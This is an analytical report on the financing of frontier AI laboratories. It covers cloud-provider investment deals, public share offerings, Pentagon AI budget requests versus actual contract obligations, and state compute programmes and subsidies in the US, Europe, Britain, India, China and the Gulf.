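The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, used its legal powers to examine Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's contracts with Anthropic. Its staff published their findings in January 2025 in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The cloud companies received shares in the developers and rights to part of their revenue, and in some cases consultation rights, certain powers of control and some exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud. The partners also shared sensitive technical and business information.

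The staff worried that such deals could make it harder for a laboratory to change suppliers and for rivals to obtain chips and engineers. They did not find that any company had broken the law. The contracts have changed a great deal since.

Microsoft has gradually given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with cloud computing. In January 2025 it accepted instead a right to match other suppliers' offers on new capacity. It gave up that right too in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft kept a large stake in OpenAI and a share of its revenue, which press reports had put at 20%.

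A funder can also have influence without formal power. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, when Microsoft had no seat on it. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow, and Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave, and Microsoft's offer helped bring Altman back by making that threat credible. Few other employers had the computers the staff needed to continue their work.

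Anthropic has tried harder to keep votes away from its suppliers. Its *Form S-1* (2026) shows that strategic partners mainly hold Class N shares, which normally carry no vote. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects a majority of the board. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports the stakes expected after the listing. Amazon's would exceed the 12% cap in its contract, but Amazon can waive the cap.

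The suppliers still have other kinds of influence. Amazon's remaining $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion as the companies meet targets for computing capacity. Google's further $20 billion depends on revenue targets and on conditions in other compute contracts. These terms reward Anthropic for growing quickly and using more compute, though they may matter less if it already wants to grow as quickly as it can.

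The hyperscalers also sell Anthropic's products through their online software marketplaces, which brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. But they compete with Anthropic too. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Anthropic has warned investors that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first and learn about its plans from what it orders.

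### Whether share markets have loosened the hold

Selling shares to the public has made Anthropic much less dependent on the hyperscalers for money. About 78% of the $119.5 billion came through the public offering. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, so the listing could have raised this to as much as $266 billion. That is more than seven times the $35 billion that Amazon and Google had conditionally offered.

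Anthropic's dependence on the cloud companies for machines has hardly changed since its listing. The contracts it signed beforehand run well into the 2030s, and it could not build equivalent data centres in a few months, however much cash it had. It spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which makes it harder for any one supplier to dictate terms. Through a new programme called Anthropic Direct, it also leases chips for dedicated sites that other companies build and run. Much of this equipment still comes through Broadcom.

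The buyers in Anthropic's $26 billion placement were all suppliers: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. They bought more of the company when it needed them least, presumably because they expected to profit from the shares or to protect future sales. The purchase gave them no ordinary voting rights.

OpenAI's position is weaker. In November it was raising another $30 billion privately before its own planned listing, and it had reduced its target valuation to $1.25 trillion. Public investors may still provide the money it needs, but they will first see its losses and contracts in detail. xAI reached the share market through a company whose other businesses made the shares easier to sell. Share markets have given the richest laboratories another source of money, but a new laboratory without large revenue or a famous parent company would struggle to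 use it.

### What a fall in valuations would do

A laboratory's compute bills stay the same when its share price falls. A laboratory that raises $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion gives new investors about 6% of the company. If its share price fell 80%, it would have to give them 25% to raise the same amount. Anthropic could delay such a sale, since its cash after listing may nearly match its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft over the next decade. OpenAI has larger losses, so it would have less time before it needed to raise money.

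A fall that large is possible. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required annual revenue of $345–450 billion by 2030 and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) of 40–50%. If the margin dropped below 35%, the company's fair value would fall by 70–81%. Price competition could push the margin that low. Price cuts and discounts already took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026. In early December, though, the shares were trading above $110, a third higher than the listing price.

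The hyperscalers would lose money on both their stakes and their sales. Amazon valued its stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Losing half of that would exceed its 2025 profit of about $78 billion, although the loss would not use up cash. Lost orders would do more lasting damage. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the contracts that AIStockWire counts, and OpenAI accounts for all of Oracle's.

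If an AI laboratory stopped paying, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could rely on their other businesses, but smaller suppliers may not be able to. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's yearly commitment to Nscale, a young data-centre company, is about 23 times Nscale's revenue. If a laboratory defaulted, lenders to such a company, or to a special-purpose vehicle, would be left with chips and buildings.

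Those chips would still work, and with fewer customers their rental price would probably drop. Universities, small companies and governments could then afford more computing than they can now. They would have to act quickly, because AI chips lose roughly a third of their value each year.

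## Defence budgets and military contracts

The largest investors in OpenAI and Anthropic are companies and funds, not defence ministries. In April 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $58.5 billion for AI and the command systems that use it, according to the *Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. That is more than the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The request does not show that defence budgets now pay for frontier AI, however, because Congress had not passed any of it by early December and the largest part had almost no chance of passing.

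### Requests, appropriations and obligations

In the United States, the president first sends Congress a budget request. Congress then passes an appropriation, a law that lets an agency commit up to a set sum. Finally, the agency makes an obligation, a binding commitment such as a signed contract. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* notes that the request is not binding, because Congress writes its own spending bills. Large contracts also have a potential value, the most the agency could pay if it placed every order the contract allows.

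A military contract's ceiling can be far higher than the amount the government has committed to spend. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI for prototypes of military and office uses of its models, with a ceiling of $200 million. The Pentagon obligated just under $2 million at signing, so reporting the ceiling as spending overstated the commitment about a hundredfold.

Money that Congress has granted can also go unused. In the summer of 2025 Congress gave the Pentagon about $150 billion through reconciliation, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Almost a year later the Pentagon had obligated only half of it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Budget documents call such money "mandatory" to distinguish it from the "discretionary" money in yearly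 appropriations, although Congress has no duty to pass a reconciliation bill.

### What the $58.5 billion contains

The request is for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. It covers both AI and joint command and control, which links the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the armed services in one network.

| Part of the request | Amount |
|---|---|
| "Sovereign AI Arsenal" | $46.0 billion |
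| – data centres and a first fleet of chips | $29.5 billion |
| – operating money for the Defense Information Systems Agency | $12.3 billion |
| – equipment for the same agency | $4.2 billion |
| Building AI into military platforms, systems and office work | $6.8 billion |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network (command and targeting software) | $2.3 billion |
| Research and development of AI methods | $2.2 billion |
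| Not itemised | $1.2 billion |
| **Total** | **$58.5 billion** |

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) breaks down the $46 billion and shows that the Pentagon wanted all of it from a new reconciliation bill. Officials used the name "AI Arsenal" for the whole $46 billion in the general overview, but for only $29.5 billion of it in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026). DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* covered the $29.5 billion, while Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* treated the smallest slice, $4.2 billion, as the whole programme. Adding the three figures would count $33.7 billion twice.

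The same reconciliation request also included $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", whose details are secret, and $500 million for AI showcase projects. Some or all of this money may already be part of the $58.5 billion, so adding it to that figure could count it twice.

### What the AI Arsenal would have bought

The Pentagon planned to spend the $29.5 billion on building data centres at several sites and buying the first chips for them. The data centres would be secure enough for top-secret intelligence work. The Pentagon wanted to stop buying small, scattered clusters of chips. An official told DefenseScoop that the government would own the new infrastructure and use it to support AI across the federal government.

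The plan was large for a government but ordinary by hyperscaler standards. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $29.5 billion would build about three-quarters of a gigawatt, though hardened sites for secret work probably cost more than commercial ones. The Pentagon meant to spend the full $46 billion over several years, and that total is about 5% of what TrendForce expects the nine largest cloud companies to invest in 2026 alone.

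The government would not have owned all the facilities either. Part of the $46 billion was for "contractor owned contractor operated" facilities, so some of the money would have helped companies pay for their own data centres. The rest of the plan included regional computing centres, small units in containers for use near the front, and what the Department of War calls a "strategic training core", which suggests the Pentagon wanted to train or adapt some models itself. But DefenseScoop describes the department as in a hurry to use commercial models for military purposes, and nothing in the request resembles a frontier laboratory's research budget. The $2.2 billion for research on AI methods is little more than a third of what Anthropic spent on R&D compute in the first half of 2026.

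The chips would also have needed replacing. If half of the $29.5 billion had gone on chips, they would have lost about $5 billion in value in the first year. The Pentagon plans to spend no more than $440 million a year up to 2031 through the regular budget line it would have used to buy them, which also has to cover other equipment. Other accounts could have covered some of the upkeep, but without more special bills the arsenal would have fallen behind the frontier within a few years.

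### The separate drone request

Another large figure often appears next to the AI request. The Pentagon sought $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones and the software to control them, up from $225.9 million the year before. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* reports that only $1 billion of this was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, and it breaks down as follows:

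- $16.9 billion for buying unmanned aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles
- $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones
- $13.5 billion for logistics, including leased sites and thousands of containers
- $4.5 billion for software and other systems that let drones work together
- $4.3 billion for training, staff and exercises

Only the $4.5 billion is mainly for AI, and it would pay for control software and testing. Adding the two requests gives over $110 billion for "military AI", but most of that is for drones, interceptors and shipping containers. The Pentagon's budget also has a $54.0 billion total for autonomous systems, which includes $39.2 billion of the same drone money.

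### The bill that did not come

Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, gave three reasons for seeking $350 billion through reconciliation: the Pentagon would have more freedom over when to obligate the money, it wanted one-off increases for some programmes, and some of the technology was changing quickly. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration's defence request assumed a reconciliation bill for the second year running. Congress passed the first bill, but this time the Pentagon was counting on more than twice as much money as in 2025.

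*'Not an option'* (Insinna, 2026) reported in June that two senior Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee, Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, did not expect the bill to pass. The House Appropriations Committee approved its own $1.1 trillion defence bill that month on a party-line vote, leaving the dispute over the other $350 billion open, according to MeriTalk. The committee also demanded scrutiny of data centres planned for military bases (Picon (2026), in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). Republicans did pass a reconciliation bill in the summer, but it gave nearly $70 billion to immigration enforcement.

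Democrats then won the House in the November elections. *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) reported that reconciliation was probably no longer possible and that the likely next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about capping defence spending at $1 trillion. House Republicans had 16 working days left in the majority. *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reported that they would reject the package unless it came with spending cuts, though Senate leaders still called it an option.

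Mike Rogers, the committee's Republican chair, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". According to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026), he thought Congress might still pass a smaller bill to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. Such a bill would leave little money for data centres. On 23 November Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said Congress had run out of time for reconciliation and that the final defence total would probably be nearer $1 trillion (Beinart (2026), in *Coons*).

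The Senate's regular defence bill restores some of the lost items. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation request into discretionary funds, including $40.6 billion for multi-year munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters. That leaves about $13 billion for everything else the Pentagon had requested through reconciliation, and the drone group's extra $3 billion probably comes out of that. Even if all $13 billion went to the AI Arsenal, which is very unlikely, it would cover less than 30% of the $46 billion.

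The Senate Appropriations Committee objects to both the amount and the use of reconciliation to provide it. It argues that one-off money cannot support programmes that need steady funding, and that programmes funded this way get no extension when Congress misses its deadline and temporarily continues the previous year's budget. The committee's own bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is a draft from 15 November, and the House and Senate still have to agree on a final version.

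### What the government has actually signed

Contracts are better evidence of spending than budget requests. For the Brookings Institution study *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched federal contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI". They searched in three rounds, each covering contracts that had taken effect since the previous one.

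| Contracts taking effect | Obligated | Potential value | Obligated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 – January 2022 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
| January 2022 – September 2023 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| September 2023 – March 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

Denford and colleagues label the rounds 2022, 2024 and 2026 and sometimes call the sums a budget, so they can look like yearly spending. The $7.2 billion covers about 30 months, which is roughly $2.9 billion a year. The previous round covered about 20 months. Average monthly obligations therefore grew about sevenfold between the two rounds, while the totals grew nearly elevenfold.

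The $91.8 billion is much less firm. Most of it is in contracts that set a high spending ceiling and leave the price of each order for later, which helps explain why the obligated share has fallen so much. The government can buy up to the ceiling but may never use most of it.

The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the potential value but signed only 76% of the contracts (1,319 of 1,743), so its dominance comes largely from a few contracts with very high ceilings. Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. It reports 657 defence contracts for 2024, although its dataset for that round has only 489 contracts from all agencies. It also reports that the department's potential value rose by 1,605%, but its own figures of $4.3 billion and $90.7 billion imply a rise of about 2,000%. These errors don't change the overall picture, but they are a reason not to rely on any single percentage.

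A keyword search also has limits, since it can include contracts in which AI is a minor feature and miss contracts that never mention it. It may miss the Pentagon's main cloud contract, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared since 2022. That contract has a ceiling of $9 billion over several years, while the four companies' capital investments totalled about $340 billion in 2025 alone.

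Most of the contracts appear to buy services. Denford and colleagues put 98% of the spending in two industry categories: professional, scientific and technical services, and information, which includes software and data processing. Many contracts had no category yet, however, and the dollar amounts they report for the two categories are so small that they may come from the earlier round. Large vendors now hold most of the contract value. In the 2024 round, they already included the consultancies Booz Allen Hamilton and Accenture Federal Services and the data-analysis company Palantir. Such companies fit existing models into military systems, whereas ARPA in the 1960s paid researchers to invent the methods.

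### What the laboratories earn from the military

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, they take in more in four weeks than the federal government obligated to all the AI vendors in the Brookings count over two and a half years.

The laboratories' direct military contracts are smaller still. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements with the same $200 million ceiling as OpenAI's. Receiving the full amount in a single year would have added about 1.5% to OpenAI's 2025 revenue and just over 4% to Anthropic's. Some military money also reaches the laboratories indirectly, when a cloud company or a contractor such as Palantir pays to use a model, but nobody has published a total.

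Early in 2026, the defence secretary labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models, and federal agencies largely stopped working with the company. Its third-quarter revenue was still almost four times its revenue for all of 2025. Anthropic might have grown even faster with the Pentagon as a customer, but it clearly didn't need the Pentagon's money to pay for its compute.

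xAI is the partial exception. Its parent, SpaceX, launches military satellites and sells communications to the armed forces, so defence money helps to support a company that also trains frontier models. The Pentagon pays SpaceX for rockets and satellites, however, and SpaceX decides how much of its income to put into AI. Investors supplied far more when they bought $75 billion of its shares in June.

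### China and Europe

China publishes very few comparable figures. Its government announces a total defence budget each year, about 1.8 trillion yuan (some $250 billion) in 2025, but does not list AI spending separately, so outsiders study procurement notices. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University examined 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 and estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, similar to their estimate for the American military. The data are now old, and public notices leave out secret purchases.

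American supporters of military AI spending often point to Chinese investment, which Defence Blog describes as heavy without giving a sum. China's military could be spending several times the 2020 estimate, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. Still, there is some evidence that the military does not fund China's frontier models, since DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Alibaba has a large cloud business.

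European governments publish more figures, and the sums are small. The European Defence Fund has about €7.3 billion for 2021–2027 to cover every kind of military research and development, from ships to satellites. France's defence ministry has an AI agency with a budget of around €300 million a year. The ministry is a customer of Mistral AI, the leading French laboratory. In 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, more than four times the agency's annual budget.

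### Funder, customer or would-be owner

Secret budgets could raise the American figures, but probably not by enough to make defence a main funder. The US government publishes its total intelligence spending, which was about $106 billion in fiscal 2024 across civilian and military programmes. That pays for satellites, listening stations and tens of thousands of staff. If a tenth went to AI, that would be about $11 billion, less than a quarter of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026.

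A laboratory's total revenue would include secret sales, even if the laboratory couldn't name the buyer. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use. That leaves about a fifth for subscribers, governments and everyone else, although some agencies may buy through a contractor that counts as a business. OpenAI and SpaceX publish less detailed accounts, so secret sales could make up a larger share of their revenue.

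This evidence suggests that the American military is a minor customer of frontier AI. It buys services built on models that private investors and commercial customers have already paid for. It also sought $46 billion for fiscal 2027 to own computing on the scale of a single large commercial site, but Congress has so far not provided the money. Even with the full amount, the Pentagon would own the buildings and chips but still depend on a handful of companies for the best models to run on them.

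## Civilian industrial policy and state investment funds

Outside defence, governments support AI in four ways. They provide computers for researchers, give grants and loans (mostly to chip factories), buy shares in companies, and make private data centres cheaper through tax rules, land, permits and electricity. The national programmes of the 1980s paid mainly for research, whereas most of the new money goes into machines and buildings.

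### Public computers

Users of a public AI computer receive time on chips instead of money. An agency buys a machine or reserves part of one, researchers apply by describing their projects, and reviewers divide up the hours. At the rental price used earlier, a team that receives a million chip-hours saves about $2 million.

The American scheme for universities, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), has stayed small. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The National Science Foundation (NSF) instead began a pilot in January 2024, using time on existing government machines and donations from companies, including $30 million of computing and software from Nvidia and $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft. In 2025 NSF offered up to $35 million over five years for an organisation to run a permanent version. That would pay for staff and coordination,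 but not a large machine.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, has much more political support. Led by the Department of Energy, it aims to speed up scientific research with AI, using the department's supercomputers and data. Burt (2026) reported in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that the White House announced more than $5 billion of federal commitments in July 2026. According to GovConWire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*, these include up to $560 million from NSF, mainly for automated laboratories and data, and planned Pentagon spending of over $200 million for fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion for fiscal 2027. Congress had not passed a final defence budget for fiscal 2027 by early December.

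Congress gave the Department of Energy $769 million for AI in fiscal 2025 and $889 million in fiscal 2026, and the department requested $1.97 billion for fiscal 2027, according to its *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Of the requested amount, $1.2 billion would go to a new office for AI and quantum computing, which would pay for several supercomputers and for Genesis. Funding for the department's other AI programmes would fall by about 13%.

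Some of the growth may come from cuts to other science. The Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* proposes cutting the Office of Science from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion, a reduction almost as large as the new office's budget. Biological and environmental research would lose more than half its funding. Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

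Most Genesis Mission money so far has gone to research projects. The Department of Energy awarded more than $320 million in December 2025, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297 projects. Of the 278 selected by July, universities led 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four.

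Lux, the first Genesis supercomputer, went live at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November 2026 (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). Oak Ridge had aimed for early 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics. Reuters reported in 2025 that the Department of Energy would host the machine, companies would supply the equipment and capital, and both sides would share the computing time.

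Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago is due to get two larger machines, Equinox and Solstice, in partnership with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle. Equinox will have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and is due in 2026, according to the laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. Solstice would have 100,000, but it has no published opening date, and it is unclear who will pay for it. At the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier, its hardware would cost $4 billion, about twice what the department requested for all its AI work in fiscal 2027. It would still have only about a fifth of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

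### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union has the largest public plan for AI computing outside the United States and China. In July 2026 it invited companies to build up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres for training and running AI models. The headline figure is about €30 billion, of which €20 billion is meant to come from private investors and €10 billion from the EU and its member states. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) points out that only about €1 billion was committed.

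Under the EU's AI gigafactory tender, the EU and the participating states promise to buy computing time once a site is running, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The EU doesn't pay to build anything. Its purchases can equal at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the states must at least match them. For €5 billion of equipment, the EU would promise up to €850 million and the states at least as much. The companies would have to raise the whole €5 billion first, but they could show their lenders that public buyers had already committed to purchases worth about a third of it.

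The sums per site are fixed in advance. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, each of four smaller sites can get up to €100 million from the EU when it opens and €400 million after it expands. Each of three larger sites can get up to €200 million and then €800 million. The totals are up to €1 billion for the first phase and €4 billion for the second. The second phase depends on an EU budget that the member states have yet to adopt. France plans to contribute €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*.

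None of the EU's planned AI gigafactories exists yet. The original deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had received no bids and had extended the deadline to 3 December. The absence of bids three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies often submit large bids at the last moment. *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), from EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body, extended the deadline for the smaller sites a second time, to February 2027, so that member states could finish budgeting their shares. The winners then have up to 18 months from signing to start operating, so the first sites may not open until 2028.

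Researchers and companies already have free or subsidised access to smaller European machines. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists 12 supercomputers and 19 "AI factories", centres that help companies and researchers use the supercomputers. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that the fastest machine, JUPITER in Germany, ranks fifth in the world. That ranking leaves out many company machines. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reports that Europe's most powerful AI factory has 25,000 high-performance processors.

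### Britain and India

Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol that has 5,448 Nvidia chips and opened fully in July 2025. A smaller machine in Cambridge has about 1,000 Intel chips. Academics and small companies apply for free computing time, and the government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, has priority access. A new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects in 2024, then promised in 2025 to spend about £1 billion expanding the resource twentyfold by 2030. That would give it the equivalent of roughly 110,000 H100 chips, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has today.

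India subsidises the use of chips that private data-centre companies own and rent out. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, has ₹103.7 billion (about $1.2 billion) over five years, a little under half of it for computing. The government pays up to 40% of the rent for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. By early 2026 about 38,000 chips were available through the scheme, at an average of around ₹65 (less than a dollar) per chip per hour.

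| Programme | Money announced | Money committed | Chips running | Who may use them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | $2.6 billion over six years (2023 proposal) | small NSF budgets and company donations | time on existing machines | US researchers and teachers |
| Genesis Mission (US) | over $5 billion | $889 million for all Energy Department AI in fiscal 2026 | Lux, since November 2026 | national laboratories and funded project teams |
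| EU gigafactories | €10 billion public, €20 billion private | about €1 billion from the EU, plus national shares | none | companies, researchers and public bodies, including customers outside the EU |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | about £1 billion to 2030 | £225 million for Isambard-AI, plus the Cambridge machine | about 6,500 | UK researchers, small companies and government |
| IndiaAI Mission | $1.2 billion over five years | the same sum, approved by the cabinet | about 38,000, privately owned | Indian start-ups, researchers and public bodies |

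These machines are large enough for some serious training. India gave the start-up Sarvam AI the use of 4,096 H100 chips for six months, or about 18 million chip-hours, more than six times what DeepSeek reported for V3. Europe's 25,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months at the speed assumed earlier. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less computing than that. But one team would need the whole machine, which hundreds of teams share. The team would also need much more computing for experiments before the final run.

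### Chip factories and Intel's shares

The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip factories. Companies receive their awards in stages as they finish buildings and start production, and they can also get loans. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, won $6.6 billion for its factories in Arizona. It has since raised its planned investment there to $165 billion, so the grant covers only 4% of the total. A tax credit is worth much more. It now refunds 35% of the cost of chip factories and their equipment if construction starts by the end of 2026. TSMC would receive up to $58 billion if its whole plan qualified.

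This support moves chip production to the United States, and the law's purpose was to reduce dependence on Taiwan. It has little effect on who can afford frontier AI, because Nvidia and Google can buy from TSMC wherever its factories are, and a laboratory still has to pay for the finished chips.

In August 2025 the government converted its remaining support for Intel into shares. Intel had yet to receive $5.7 billion in grants awarded under the act and $3.2 billion awarded for a secure production programme for the military. The government used the combined $8.9 billion to buy 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, about 17% below the market price, which gave it 9.9% of the company. In return, it dropped its rights to reclaim earlier grants or share in the profits of the projects they funded.

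Taxpayers thus got shares for money that the government had already promised, and they will gain if Intel recovers. The government got little formal control, since it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It received an option to buy another 5% of the company cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories. Intel makes few of the chips used to train frontier models, so the stake gives the government almost no direct control over the laboratories that train them.

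### China's funds, vouchers and data centres

China has used state equity for much longer. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, buys shares in chipmakers and their suppliers, including SMIC, the country's largest contract chip manufacturer. It raised ¥139 billion in 2014, ¥204 billion in 2019 and ¥344 billion (about $48 billion) in 2024, mainly from the finance ministry, state banks and local governments. The results have been mixed. SMIC can make AI chips for Huawei, but they are less advanced than Nvidia's. In 2022, anti-corruption investigators detained several of the fund's executives.

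A newer national AI fund in China has about ¥60 billion, and cities also invest. In March 2025 Z.ai raised about ¥1.8 billion ($250 million) in rounds backed by city-owned funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. That is more than the $183 million it spent on R&D compute in the first half of the year. State money can therefore make a real difference to a lab some distance behind the leaders, because a few hundred million dollars pays for a year of its compute.

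Local governments also subsidise computing directly. A company with a compute voucher rents chips from an approved data centre, and the city pays part of the bill. Shanghai announced ¥600 million of these vouchers in 2025. Some provinces cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips, which helps offset the chips' higher power consumption. Since 2022 a national plan has steered data centres toward western provinces with cheap power, and state-owned telephone companies have built many of them.

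Much of that capacity was of little use to AI developers, at least at first. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that many new centres stood largely idle, and Chinese media reported that up to 80% of new capacity was unused. Local officials and property companies had built these centres without the fast networks that large training runs need, or too far from users to respond to them quickly.

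China is the strongest case for the view that states have taken over the funding of frontier AI. Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that the Chinese government would account for up to ¥400 billion ($56 billion) of the country's AI investment that year, against about $24 billion from its large internet companies. If that is right, the state was the largest investor in Chinese AI infrastructure. But such estimates depend on what counts as AI, and spending on idle data centres doesn't help anyone train a model. Private companies also invest heavily, and Alibaba alone promised ¥380 billion over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure.

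### Tax, land, permits and power

American companies that buy servers normally deduct the cost from their taxable profit over six tax years. A July 2025 tax law gave them a permanent option to deduct the whole cost in the first year.

Suppose a company buys $100 million of servers and pays the 21% federal tax rate. On the normal schedule it deducts $20 million in the first year, which saves $4.2 million in tax. If it can deduct the full cost immediately, it saves $21 million that year, but it has no deductions left and its later tax bills are $16.8 million higher in total. The subsidy is in effect an interest-free loan from the government. If the company discounts future money at 7% a year, the loan is worth $2.3 million, or 2.3% of the purchase price.

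The American hyperscalers accounted for about 89% of the nine cloud companies' capital spending in 2025. TrendForce forecasts that the nine will spend $957 billion in 2026. If the American companies keep their share and spend 60% of it on servers, as Alphabet does, they will buy about $510 billion of servers. The write-off would let them postpone about $86 billion of tax in the first year. The lasting benefit would be about $12 billion, or between $9 billion and $16 billion at discount rates of 5% and 10%. This estimate is rough because some servers are abroad and don't qualify, while other data-centre equipment does. For the economy as a whole, Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the rule would cost $363 billion over ten years.

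Companies that already make profits gain the most. OpenAI makes large losses, so it has little tax to postpone and benefits only if a cloud company passes on some of its saving through lower rents. The subsidy therefore slightly strengthens the hyperscalers' position as owners of the machines. The same 2025 law also funded Genesis, including cloud computing and AI models, but on a far smaller scale.

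American states add their own tax breaks. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, doesn't charge sales tax on their equipment, and the state legislature's auditors put the value of that exemption at $928 million in fiscal 2023. The federal government has also tried to speed up construction. A July 2025 executive order shortened environmental reviews for large data centres and opened federal land to them, and the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for them. In November 2025 the department lent $1 billion toward restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy for 20 years.

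Support through the power grid is harder to see, because households may pay for it. If a utility builds lines for a data centre that closes early, other customers can end up paying for them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) warns that public guarantees, tax concessions and regulated utility investment can move losses onto households while investors keep the gains. Ohio has responded to this risk with special tariffs that place more of it on large users.

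### Gulf investment funds

The Gulf states invest in AI through sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, and through companies those funds control. Unlike most governments, they buy shares in foreign AI laboratories. They have cheap energy and large savings from oil and gas, but they need American permission to import the best chips.

MGX, which Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. It is also a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of American data centres, to which it reportedly pledged about $7 billion. The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025 and has also backed xAI. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, invested $3 billion in xAI just before SpaceX acquired it, and received SpaceX shares in exchange for its stake.

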